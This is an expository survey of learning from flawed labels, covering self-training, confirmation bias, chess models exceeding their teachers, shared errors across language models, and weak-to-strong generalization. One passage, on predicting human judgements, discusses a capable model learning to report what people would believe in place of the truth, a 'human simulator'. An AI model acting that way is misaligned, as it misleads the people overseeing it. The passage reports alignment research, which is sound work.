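The reported student errors are the worst of five training runs. The student corrected most of the mislabelled negative reviews but made no progress on the positive ones, as the theory predicted. This evidence is encouraging but thin. The teacher's error rate was also three times as high on the positive reviews, so comparing two classes cannot show that expansion made the difference. Lang and colleagues had to estimate the expansion with a heuristic search, which may miss the sets that expand least.

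The student did fairly well on reviews that contained neither word, with errors of at most 16% and 29%. In *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) reports both effects, correction and extension to unlabelled items, for language models trained on answers they had given with worked examples in the prompt.

### Confirmation bias

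Self-training can also entrench errors, because a network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied a network that updated its own pseudo-labels after every pass through the data.

Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog a 55% probability of "wolf". If the pseudo-label is "wolf", training raises that probability, and the network starts the next round more confident in its mistake. Soft labels alone would not do this, because the network's output already matches them. But the training objective that Arazo and colleagues used also pushes the network to concentrate its probabilities, which raises the 55% in a similar way. They found that the network's certainty on the images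 it got wrong rose sharply during training.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 validation images that the network misclassified, depending on how many training images had true labels.

| Method | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

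A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone misclassified about 44% of the test images. It benefited from extra augmentation, so the comparison is not exact, but the plain pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good. At an average error of 44%, at least one class has more than a third of its pictures mislabelled, so the theorem by Wei, Shen and colleagues does not apply. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes another guarantee that also holds only if the first labeller's error is below a fixed constant. Noisy Student's first teacher, by contrast, was right 85% of the time.

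*Mixup* trains the network on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions. This makes the network less confident and less able to fit individual wrong labels. A minimum number of labelled images per batch matters because, if only 500 of the 50,000 images are labelled, a random batch of 100 would contain only about one. The minimum can only help with mistakes that the labelled images contradict, so it doesn't help with kinds of pictures that are missing from them.

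The method also assumes that all classes are equally common, since one part of the objective pushes the average prediction towards equal shares. The two remedies work better for some networks than for others. With both remedies and 500 labels, a different architecture still had an error of 29.5%.

### Which pseudo-labels to trust

Many methods try to reduce confirmation bias by training only on confident predictions. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes three popular versions. FixMatch uses a fixed confidence threshold, FlexMatch adapts the threshold to each class, and FreeMatch adjusts it automatically. All three rely on confidence being a good guide to accuracy. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025) warns that confident errors can accumulate, especially when some classes are rare or the new data differ from the labelled data.

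Filtering out inaccurate pseudo-labels can still leave the student with little to learn. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), pseudo-labels for cloud photographs that passed a 95% confidence threshold were much more accurate than the rejected ones. But they mostly belonged to easy pictures, while the classifier's remaining errors were concentrated in mixed skies and similar-looking cloud types, so the pseudo-labels brought only limited improvements.

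A separate verifier can replace the model's own confidence. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small one to recognise correct reasoning, because language models are often overconfident about their own reasoning. This only helps with mistakes that the verifier does not share.

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) changes how a speech recogniser uses its teacher's transcripts. The student produces several transcripts of a recording, and training favours those closer to the teacher's. Suppose the teacher has one word wrong. If none of the student's transcripts contains that wrong word, they all lose the same amount of reward, and the error has no effect. If the student produces the wrong word with a small probability $p$, the error's influence is proportional to $p$. The paper calls this "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", since training still reinforces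 the wrong word whenever it appears. The argument depends on teacher and student seldom making the same mistake, which is doubtful if they have the same design, like the teachers and their separately trained twins on TinyImageNet. The danger is greatest when a model supplies its own labels. For example, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding language models for agreeing with their own majority answer could reinforce a popular wrong answer.

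### When the neighbours are wrong too

Language models can also mislabel many similar examples together, as in the row of mislabelled dog pictures. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5 classify linked documents, such as research papers that cite one another. In one collection, it labelled 64.7% of the papers on databases correctly. When the researchers grouped these papers by content, accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one group to 21.6% in another. A student that follows the labels of neighbouring examples will tend to correct the errors in the first group, but in the second it may well replace the few correct labels with wrong ones.

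Thapaliya and colleagues estimate the reliability of each region without true labels, by checking how often GPT-3.5 gave a paper's neighbours the same label as the paper. Where agreement is low, their program requires higher confidence to accept a new pseudo-label. It also revises existing labels there more readily, provided enough neighbours support the change. In their tests, 56.8% of the revisions produced the correct class, and revising labels improved overall accuracy in nine of ten settings. Loss correction with a single table of error rates for the whole collection lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points.

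Agreement between neighbouring labels is a poor measure of reliability if the errors in a region are all alike. Suppose every wrong label in the group with 21.6% accuracy were the same class. A paper with that wrong label would agree with about 78% of its neighbours, and a correctly labelled paper with only about 22%, so the program would rate the wrong labels as more reliable than the right ones. Thapaliya and colleagues found that their reliability estimates were close to the true values in this collection, which suggests that GPT-3.5's mistakes there were more varied.

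## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

A student with a single teacher can correct a mistake only if the teacher gets similar items right. With many teachers, it can also correct a mistake that one teacher always makes, if most of the others avoid it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transcendence*, using human chess players as the teachers. They say a model shows "transcendence" when it performs better than every person whose data it learned from.

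The training data came from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The three networks, called ChessFormers, have about 50 million parameters each. One trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the last up to 1500, which is roughly the average rating. The networks learned to predict the next character in a text record of each game. Their input didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

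To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, though one passage of the paper gives about 1450 for the first. Both exceeded their ceilings only at low temperatures. The network with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed it at any temperature. Zhang and Malach (2024), in an essay also called *Transcendence*, write that the work was inspired by Maia 1, an earlier network of a different design that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

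### How a low temperature produces a vote

Temperature has the same meaning here as in distillation, but it applies when the trained model chooses a move. If the model gives move $i$ a probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it plays that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

Lowering $T$ makes the most probable move more likely, and near zero the model almost always plays it. Image classifiers normally give their most probable answer, which is equivalent to using a temperature of zero.

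Suppose a position offers one good move and two blunders. Anna and Ben each find the good move 40% of the time, but otherwise Anna plays the first blunder and Ben plays the second. A student that learns equally from both gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. The good move is therefore the student's most probable move, although each player usually blunders. If Anna and Ben both played the first blunder whenever they missed the good move, the student would give the good move 40% and that blunder 60%.

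| Temperature | Student plays the good move: different blunders | Student plays the good move: same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature thus makes the student better than both players if their blunders differ, and worse than both if they share one.

At temperature 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher. If $k$ players are equally likely to appear in every position, the student learns the average of their move probabilities. Its expected result $R$ is then the average of theirs, and an average never exceeds the largest value:

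$$R(\text{student}) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(\text{player } i) \le \max_i R(\text{player } i).$$

For the network with a ceiling of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of this gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

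A student can outperform its teachers even when each teacher's errors are systematic. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, five teachers sorted items into ten classes, each using its own slightly false rule, so each teacher's errors were entirely systematic. But the rules deviated from the truth in unrelated ways, and a student that learned from all five could beat the best of them when the deviations were large and the temperature was low.

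### One hundred and one teachers

The size of the benefit depends on how far the teachers' mistakes are independent. Suppose every position offers two moves, and each of $n$ teachers, an odd number, independently picks the right one with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$V(n,p) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

With 101 teachers who are each right 60% of the time, the expected number of right votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The vote fails only if 50 or fewer teachers are right, which happens in 2.1% of positions, so the majority is right in the other 97.9%.

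Now suppose that all the teachers make the same mistake on a fraction $s$ of positions and err independently on the rest. To keep each teacher's overall accuracy at $p$, its accuracy on the remaining positions must be $p/(1-s)$. The vote's accuracy is

$$(1-s)\,V\!\left(n, \frac{p}{1-s}\right),$$

which cannot exceed $1-s$ for any number of teachers. The middle column of results below uses $s=20\%$, so each teacher is right 75% of the time on the other positions. In the last column, each teacher is right 80% of the time on half of the positions and 40% of the time on the other half.

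| Number of teachers | Independent mistakes | Same mistake on 20% of positions | Most teachers wrong on half of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 80.0% | 51.1% |
| 1,001 | practically 100% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

With eleven teachers, the group that shares some mistakes does slightly better than the independent group, because its members are more accurate on the other positions. So the limit may be hard to see in a small group. In the last column, adding teachers eventually makes the vote worse, because a larger group more reliably picks the wrong answer on positions where most members are wrong. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a vote's error rate can be higher than the average member's, but at most twice as high. This is because a majority can be wrong only when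 at least half the members are wrong.

Mistakes can also be shared by degrees. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that each model has a normally distributed score on each question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$. If each model errs at the rate $e$, below one half, the error of a very large vote approaches

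$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For teachers who are wrong 40% of the time, this limit is 13% at $\rho=0.05$ and 31% at $\rho=0.25$. At $\rho=1$ it is 40%, so the vote brings no gain.

### Why the effect stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 play like players rated 1500 who make extra, scattered mistakes, but that players rated 1500 do not play like players rated 2000 who make such mistakes. If so, averaging can remove the scattered mistakes but not the gaps in understanding that players rated around 1500 share.

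As evidence, the researchers measured how much players varied their moves in common positions. Moves varied most in the games with a rating ceiling of 1000 and least in those with a ceiling of 1500, so the network trained on the 1500 games had less disagreement to average out. However, this measure does not show whether the most popular move is a good one. It also leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur. Counting how often the most popular move is a mistake would test the explanation more directly.

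All three networks ended up at roughly 1500, which could also mean that a network of this kind cannot play any better, but a later tournament makes that less likely. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a larger chess model and had it play 200 games against each of several others. The ChessFormer with a ceiling of 1500 was 363 rating points weaker than Badanin's model. Chess-GPT, which has the same number of parameters as the ChessFormer and also reads games as text, was only 166 points weaker. The size and format of the network therefore do not prevent better play, although differences in training other than the players' strength may have contributed to the gap between ChessFormer and Chess-GPT.

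### How often models share mistakes

Language models increasingly serve as teachers, and they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. Perhaps models, like the stronger chess players, lose their scattered mistakes first as they improve, so more of their remaining mistakes are common ones.

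In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared mistakes probably don't fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, since the vote also gave weaker models equal weight.

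*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. In the standard formula, $n$ estimates with correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so 30 estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65, and adding more could raise that only to 1.7. Repeated estimates from one model had a higher correlation of 0.91.

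These studies combined the models' answers directly instead of training students on them. But a student that learns from a mixture of those answers and gives the most probable one should have the same limit, unless it can learn the right answer from other questions.

### A random teacher for every picture

Individually poor teachers can still train a good student if their errors are scattered. In *Knowledge Distillation*, Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with 20% label noise of a fixed kind, such as cats labelled "dog". A large network that fits such labels reproduces the noise on new pictures, labelling up to a fifth of cats as dogs. Kaplun and colleagues call such a network a *sampler* because its answers resemble random draws from the noisy labels. They prove that a model that copies the label of the most similar training item is also a sampler if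 the label probabilities change gradually between similar items.

Samplers with different training sets will mislabel different cats as dogs, so about 80% of them label a typical cat correctly. Kaplun and colleagues used ten such teachers to label pictures from CIFAR-5m, a set of five million images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Each picture's label came from one of the ten, chosen at random.

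| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One teacher, no student | 81.3% |
| Vote of ten teachers, no student | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, one drawn at random per picture | 90.0% |
| Student of ten teachers, majority label | 90.2% |

Even the student with only one teacher gained 5.5 points. The teacher's errors depend on details of its training that the student can hardly predict from the picture, so they act as random errors. Drawing a teacher at random worked almost as well as having the teachers vote on every picture, and used a tenth of the computation for labelling.

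Kaplun and colleagues prove a guarantee for both random and majority labelling, provided the right label is more probable than any wrong one by at least a margin $\gamma$ on every item. The number of teachers needed grows roughly with $1/\gamma^2$. Random labelling needs about $1/\gamma^2$ times as many unlabelled items as majority labelling, because its labels are noisier. With two classes and a flip rate $\eta$, the margin is $1-2\eta$, which gives the same factor as Angluin and Laird's older result.

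The proof assumes that each teacher has separate training data. In the experiment, the teachers' training sets overlapped or were identical, so they probably shared some mistakes. Ten teachers trained on correct labels produced an accuracy of 93.4%, about three points higher.

In Badanin's chess project, a student model dropped much of its teacher's random variation but kept its systematic errors. The teacher, a large language model called Gemma-4-31B, described how people had played, and a much smaller model learned to imitate its descriptions. The student always chose its most probable next word. Its descriptions agreed with the teacher's more closely than a second attempt by the teacher did, so it had evidently removed much of the variation between attempts. But 4.5% of the student's descriptions, about the same proportion as the teacher's, contradicted the game, for example by mentioning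 a sacrifice that never happened.

Badanin then removed every set of descriptions in which an automatic check found a contradiction, about a fifth of the data. A student trained on the rest contradicted the game in 0.5% of its descriptions. Badanin used the same check to filter the data and measure the result, so the improvement may not extend to mistakes the check cannot detect. Adding a second teacher had made the results worse. That teacher often described sacrifices that were not in the game, and 14–19% of the descriptions by students trained on both teachers' descriptions contradicted the game.

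### Teachers who know different things

Zhang and colleagues' proof for temperature 1 assumes that every teacher is equally likely to label every item. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and describes other ways for a model to exceed its sources. Abreu and colleagues tested these ways on facts about fictional people and places, using simulated experts who wrote short texts about what they believed.

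When the experts' false beliefs were independent, voting worked even though most of the experts were wrong. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a small language model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. As with the digit labels, 80% of which were wrong, the false answers were spread so widely that the true answer was still usually the most common.

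Even when non-experts share a misconception, the student can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 80% of their texts in their own field. A student that imitates the texts at temperature 1 is right $0.8\times 90\% + 0.2\times 30\% = 78\%$ of the time, while each expert averages only 60% across the two fields.

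For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a student can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\bigr] > 0,$$

where $r$ is an expert's accuracy on item $x$ and $g$ is the share of the texts about $x$ that the expert writes. The more accurate expert on a topic must tend to be the one who writes more about it. This can be a demanding condition. If 10% of people know a fact and the other 90% share one false belief, those who know it must write about it more than nine times as often as the others before the truth becomes the most common answer.

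In the experiments, students came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy improved as the experts kept more strictly to their own topics, but all the experts were fairly strict. Even the least strict were five times as likely to write down a fact from a topic they knew fully as one from a topic they knew nothing about.

Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a student could combine facts when no single expert knew all of them, such as a person's birthplace from one expert's texts and that town's country from another's. A language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule scored 20%. The experts in this test never wrote anything false, so the student was filling gaps in their knowledge rather than correcting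 their errors.

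## A strong model trained by a weak one

The chess networks started from random weights, so they learned everything they knew about the game from the players. A large language model has already learned a great deal from ordinary text before it is trained on a particular task, so it may have a better answer than the label a weaker teacher gives it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, tested how far such knowledge protects a student from its teacher's mistakes. Small models supervised stronger ones, as a present-day analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

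### How much of the gap the student recovers

The language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. For each task, the researchers *fine-tuned* a small model, which means they trained it further, on correct labels for half of the data. This model then labelled the other half, and they fine-tuned a large model on its labels. To find out how well the large model could do, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. They call the result the ceiling, and they measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

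$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}} .$$

In a side experiment with images, the teacher was AlexNet, an old network that classified 56.6% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly. The student was a linear classifier on top of a newer network that had learned from unlabeled pictures. It reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's, so it recovered $7.6/18.3$, or 0.42, of the gap. A high PGR does not always mean high accuracy. A student built on a different network recovered 0.58 of its gap but reached only 60.7%, because even with correct labels it reached just 63.7%.

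On 22 sets of language tasks, all converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 0.2 of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 0.5. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers but over 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where they usually recovered about 0.1.

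The students also copied many mistakes. They often agreed with the teacher on more items than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of the items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the teacher's mistake on at least 10%. During training, students with much weaker teachers often became more accurate at first and then less accurate, even before they had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that point requires correct labels.

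### Same accuracy, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues held label accuracy fixed and changed only the pattern of the errors. They began with a simple case in which they could control exactly what the student could imitate. A mid-sized language model turned each item in SciQ, a set of science questions, into a long list of features. Teachers and students were linear classifiers on these features. Each teacher used only the first few hundred, while the student could use more. Since a student can give the extra features a weight of zero, it can reproduce any such teacher exactly. The teachers trained on 10,000 correctly labelled items and labelled another 13,000 for the students.

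These students were hardly more accurate than their teachers, and agreed with them far more often than the teachers were right. The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct ones and randomly flipped some of them to match the teachers' error rate exactly. Students trained on these flipped labels became much more accurate than the labels.

In a third version, the researchers combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the original teacher. Suppose that teacher is right 80% of the time and a fifth of its labels are flipped. Then only $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 68\%$ of the labels are correct. The student still reaches about 80%, but no higher, because it removes the random flips but copies the teacher's own mistakes.

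The test covers only one set of questions and a linear student, but it isolates the cause unusually well. In a more realistic test, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on several of the ordinary tasks, using six sets of labels that each had the same error rate as a real weak model.

| Labelling scheme | Items with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak model | those the small model gets wrong |
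| Random | arbitrary ones |
| Longest prompt | the longest texts |
| Shortest prompt | the shortest texts |
| Uncertain | those on which a strong model trained on correct labels is least confident |
| Confidently correct | those which that strong model gets right most confidently |

The PGR varied enormously between schemes, and random errors were among the easiest to overcome. Burns and colleagues also tracked how often the student agreed with its labels during training. With the weak model's labels, the student often learned the task first and then the teacher's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, it learned them much faster. With random errors, it often kept improving to the end, fitting the correct labels without fitting the wrong ones. The students normally saw the data only twice, which probably gave them little chance to memorise individual wrong labels.

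The longest-prompt scheme is nearly the same as the length teacher that mislabelled every long message, and a student can copy it using one simple feature. The last two schemes differ in where the errors lie, because uncertain items tend to be near the boundary between the classes and confidently correct ones are far from it. In Oyen and colleagues' artificial data, errors far from any boundary did the most damage.

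*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compared natural errors with random ones. Models that learned to add long numbers coped with random corruption of up to 80% of their training data. They did worse when trained on answers from earlier versions of themselves, though these were about as accurate as the randomly corrupted labels.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared a model's errors with random errors at the same rate, using medical images labeled by BiomedCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It measured students by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On two collections, with 27.2% and 20.5% of the labels wrong, students' AUC was 0.08 to 0.20 lower with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones. On a third collection, of chest X-rays with 28.3% of the labels wrong, it was 0.027 to 0.044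 higher with BiomedCLIP's errors. So a model's errors are usually harder to correct than random ones.

### The confidence loss

Fine-tuning on weak labels penalises the student whenever it disagrees with its teacher, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective, the *confidence loss*, that strengthens the student's own answers. Let $w$ be the probability the teacher gives to "yes". Let $\hat s$ be 1 if the student's own probability of "yes" is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The student's training target becomes

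$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat s .$$

The program sets the threshold so that half the items in each batch fall above it, which suits tasks where "yes" and "no" are equally common. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns only from the labels at the start, before it has learned the task.

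Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Without the extra term, the target is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards "no". At $\alpha=0.75$, the target is $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$, so training slightly strengthens the student's "yes". At this weight, the target favours the student's answer even if the teacher is certain of the opposite.

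This helps only if the student's answer is better than the teacher's. If the right answer is "yes", and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.7 but the student gives it 0.2, the target is 0.175, so the student becomes more certain of its mistake. The extra term contains no information about the truth. When teacher and student disagree on yes-or-no questions, following the student improves accuracy only if the student is right in more than half of the disagreements. Otherwise the confidence loss produces the confirmation bias that Arazo and colleagues found in self-training.

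The results fit this account. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Smaller students presumably had less of a knowledge advantage over their teachers, and for them the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the ground truth more often than the labels it had trained on.

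Several other remedies, including dropout, stronger penalties on large weights and adding random errors to the labels, did not help significantly. The researchers also tried rewarding the student for giving the same answer to rephrased versions of a question. The neighbourhood account of label correction suggests this should help, but it made no difference on the tasks they tested.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

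Burns and colleagues then made imitation as easy as possible by adding the teacher's label to every question, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could predict every label, right or wrong, by reading the end of the prompt.

| Training method | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
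| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The teacher's errors and the student's earlier knowledge were unchanged, but the student's input now included information about the errors, so errors that had been hard to predict became trivial to predict. This is the clearest demonstration that whether an error is random or systematic depends on the student.

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108, so it is compatible with no benefit. A likely reason is that the student learns within the first few steps to repeat the verdict in the prompt. After that, its own answer is the same as the teacher's, so strengthening it changes nothing.

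### Predicting what a person would say

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model* to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This works less well when people cannot tell which reply is better. Burns and colleagues describe a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody can reliably check for safety.

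Suppose people label programs as safe or unsafe, and a very capable student learns from the labels. It could learn to report whether a program is safe, or to predict whether a person would think so. The two rules agree wherever people judge correctly, but where people are wrong, the labels match only the second rule. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels would reproduce human judgement exactly and recover none of the gap. Christiano and colleagues described this danger in 2022 and called such a student a "human simulator".

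Human errors may be especially easy to imitate, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains misconceptions as well as knowledge. For a model that predicts human opinion well, it is almost as if the prompt included the teacher's verdict. The students in the main experiments had no comparable practice in predicting small models' mistakes, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their results look too favourable.

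However, larger students in the study agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate and trained on the same objective. This suggests that more capable models do not automatically copy more of these mistakes.

However, on yes-or-no questions, disagreeing with a wrong teacher means being right. The finding may therefore mean only that larger students know more of the answers, which is little evidence of how well they could imitate a teacher if imitation were easy. Comparing each student with a model of the same size trained on correct labels would help to separate knowledge from the ability to imitate, as the comparison with independently trained twins did for self-distillation. The experiment with the verdict in the prompt suggests that a student's knowledge does little to stop it from copying errors once imitation is easy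 enough.

A student that copies a mistake may still contain the information needed to correct it. On a selection of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal features. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student was fine-tuned and 78% after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for a student fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the features, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's. But training the classifier still required correct labels, which are not available when people cannot judge the answers.

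### Does it help if teacher and student differ?

If a student already makes the same mistakes as its teacher, it has no better answers with which to resist the wrong labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore asked whether the similarity of two models before training predicts how much the student will gain. Their measure compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

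$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}} .$$

On yes-or-no questions, independent models with accuracies of 70% and 80% would agree on $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=62\%$ of them. If they agree on 81%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probabilities the models give to each answer.

Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI experiment. They trained the students with the confidence loss. The more similar a student was to its teacher, the less it improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, since a student has more to learn from a teacher that is far more accurate. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was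 −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation, a modest effect.

The average accuracies also show that "weak" refers to the size of the teacher here.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The teachers had been fine-tuned on the tasks and were initially more accurate than the students. From these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap.

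To find out where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues compared the teacher with the student trained on correct labels. On items that the teacher got wrong and this student got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. It gave the teacher's wrong answer on the other 28.1%, since the questions had only two answers. On items that the teacher got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned things from the teacher that training on correct labels had not brought out. A student that made full use of both sources would reach 89.2% accuracy, which is above the usual ceiling, so its PGR would be greater than 1.

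These results do not establish that similarity causes smaller gains. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its teacher without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues consider an open problem. They also compared 130 language models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes with each other. If the trend continues, it may become harder to find teachers whose errors a capable student does not share. But the comparison was between models of similar ability, so it is not direct evidence that strong students are becoming more like weak teachers.

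Mathematical accounts explain the student's gain over its teacher in different ways. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the gain to how poorly the student fits the weak labels after training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on the student's capacity, regularisation and early stopping.

### Results with newer models

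The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. The research group EleutherAI found it consistently on 21 sets of language tasks, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3 with eight billion as the student. Most changes to the training method did not help, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement.

But the effect is often small. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same small Qwen model to teach a newer one with four billion parameters. The tasks were to judge chatbot replies, mathematical solutions and computer programs. Most established methods recovered only about 0.2 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four methods on the chatbot replies and reached 0.23.

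Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 on the same task within five days. They could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so this figure partly reflects picking the best of many results. Tests on the other two tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap for mathematics and 0.47 for programs. The second-best recovered 0.75 for mathematics but made results worse for programs. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for programs.

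Another of Claude's methods estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each item, then combines the teacher's label with the untrained student's preference. It recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chatbot replies. When Wen and colleagues tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training data, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit all of the model's knowledge, because they only asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

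## A student that can be solved exactly

A few lines of algebra show which of a teacher's errors a linear student will copy, whereas for a large language model the only way to find out is by experiment. A linear student describes each item by a fixed list of numerical features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get its prediction. Training picks the weights that minimise the mean squared difference between the predictions and the labels.

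### The copied part and the filtered part

We can treat every possible rule for labelling the items as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between the two rules' answers. The rules that the student can represent form a flat surface, like a tabletop, and the teacher's rule is usually above it. Training takes the student to the nearest point on the surface, directly below the teacher's rule. Mathematicians call this step *projection*.

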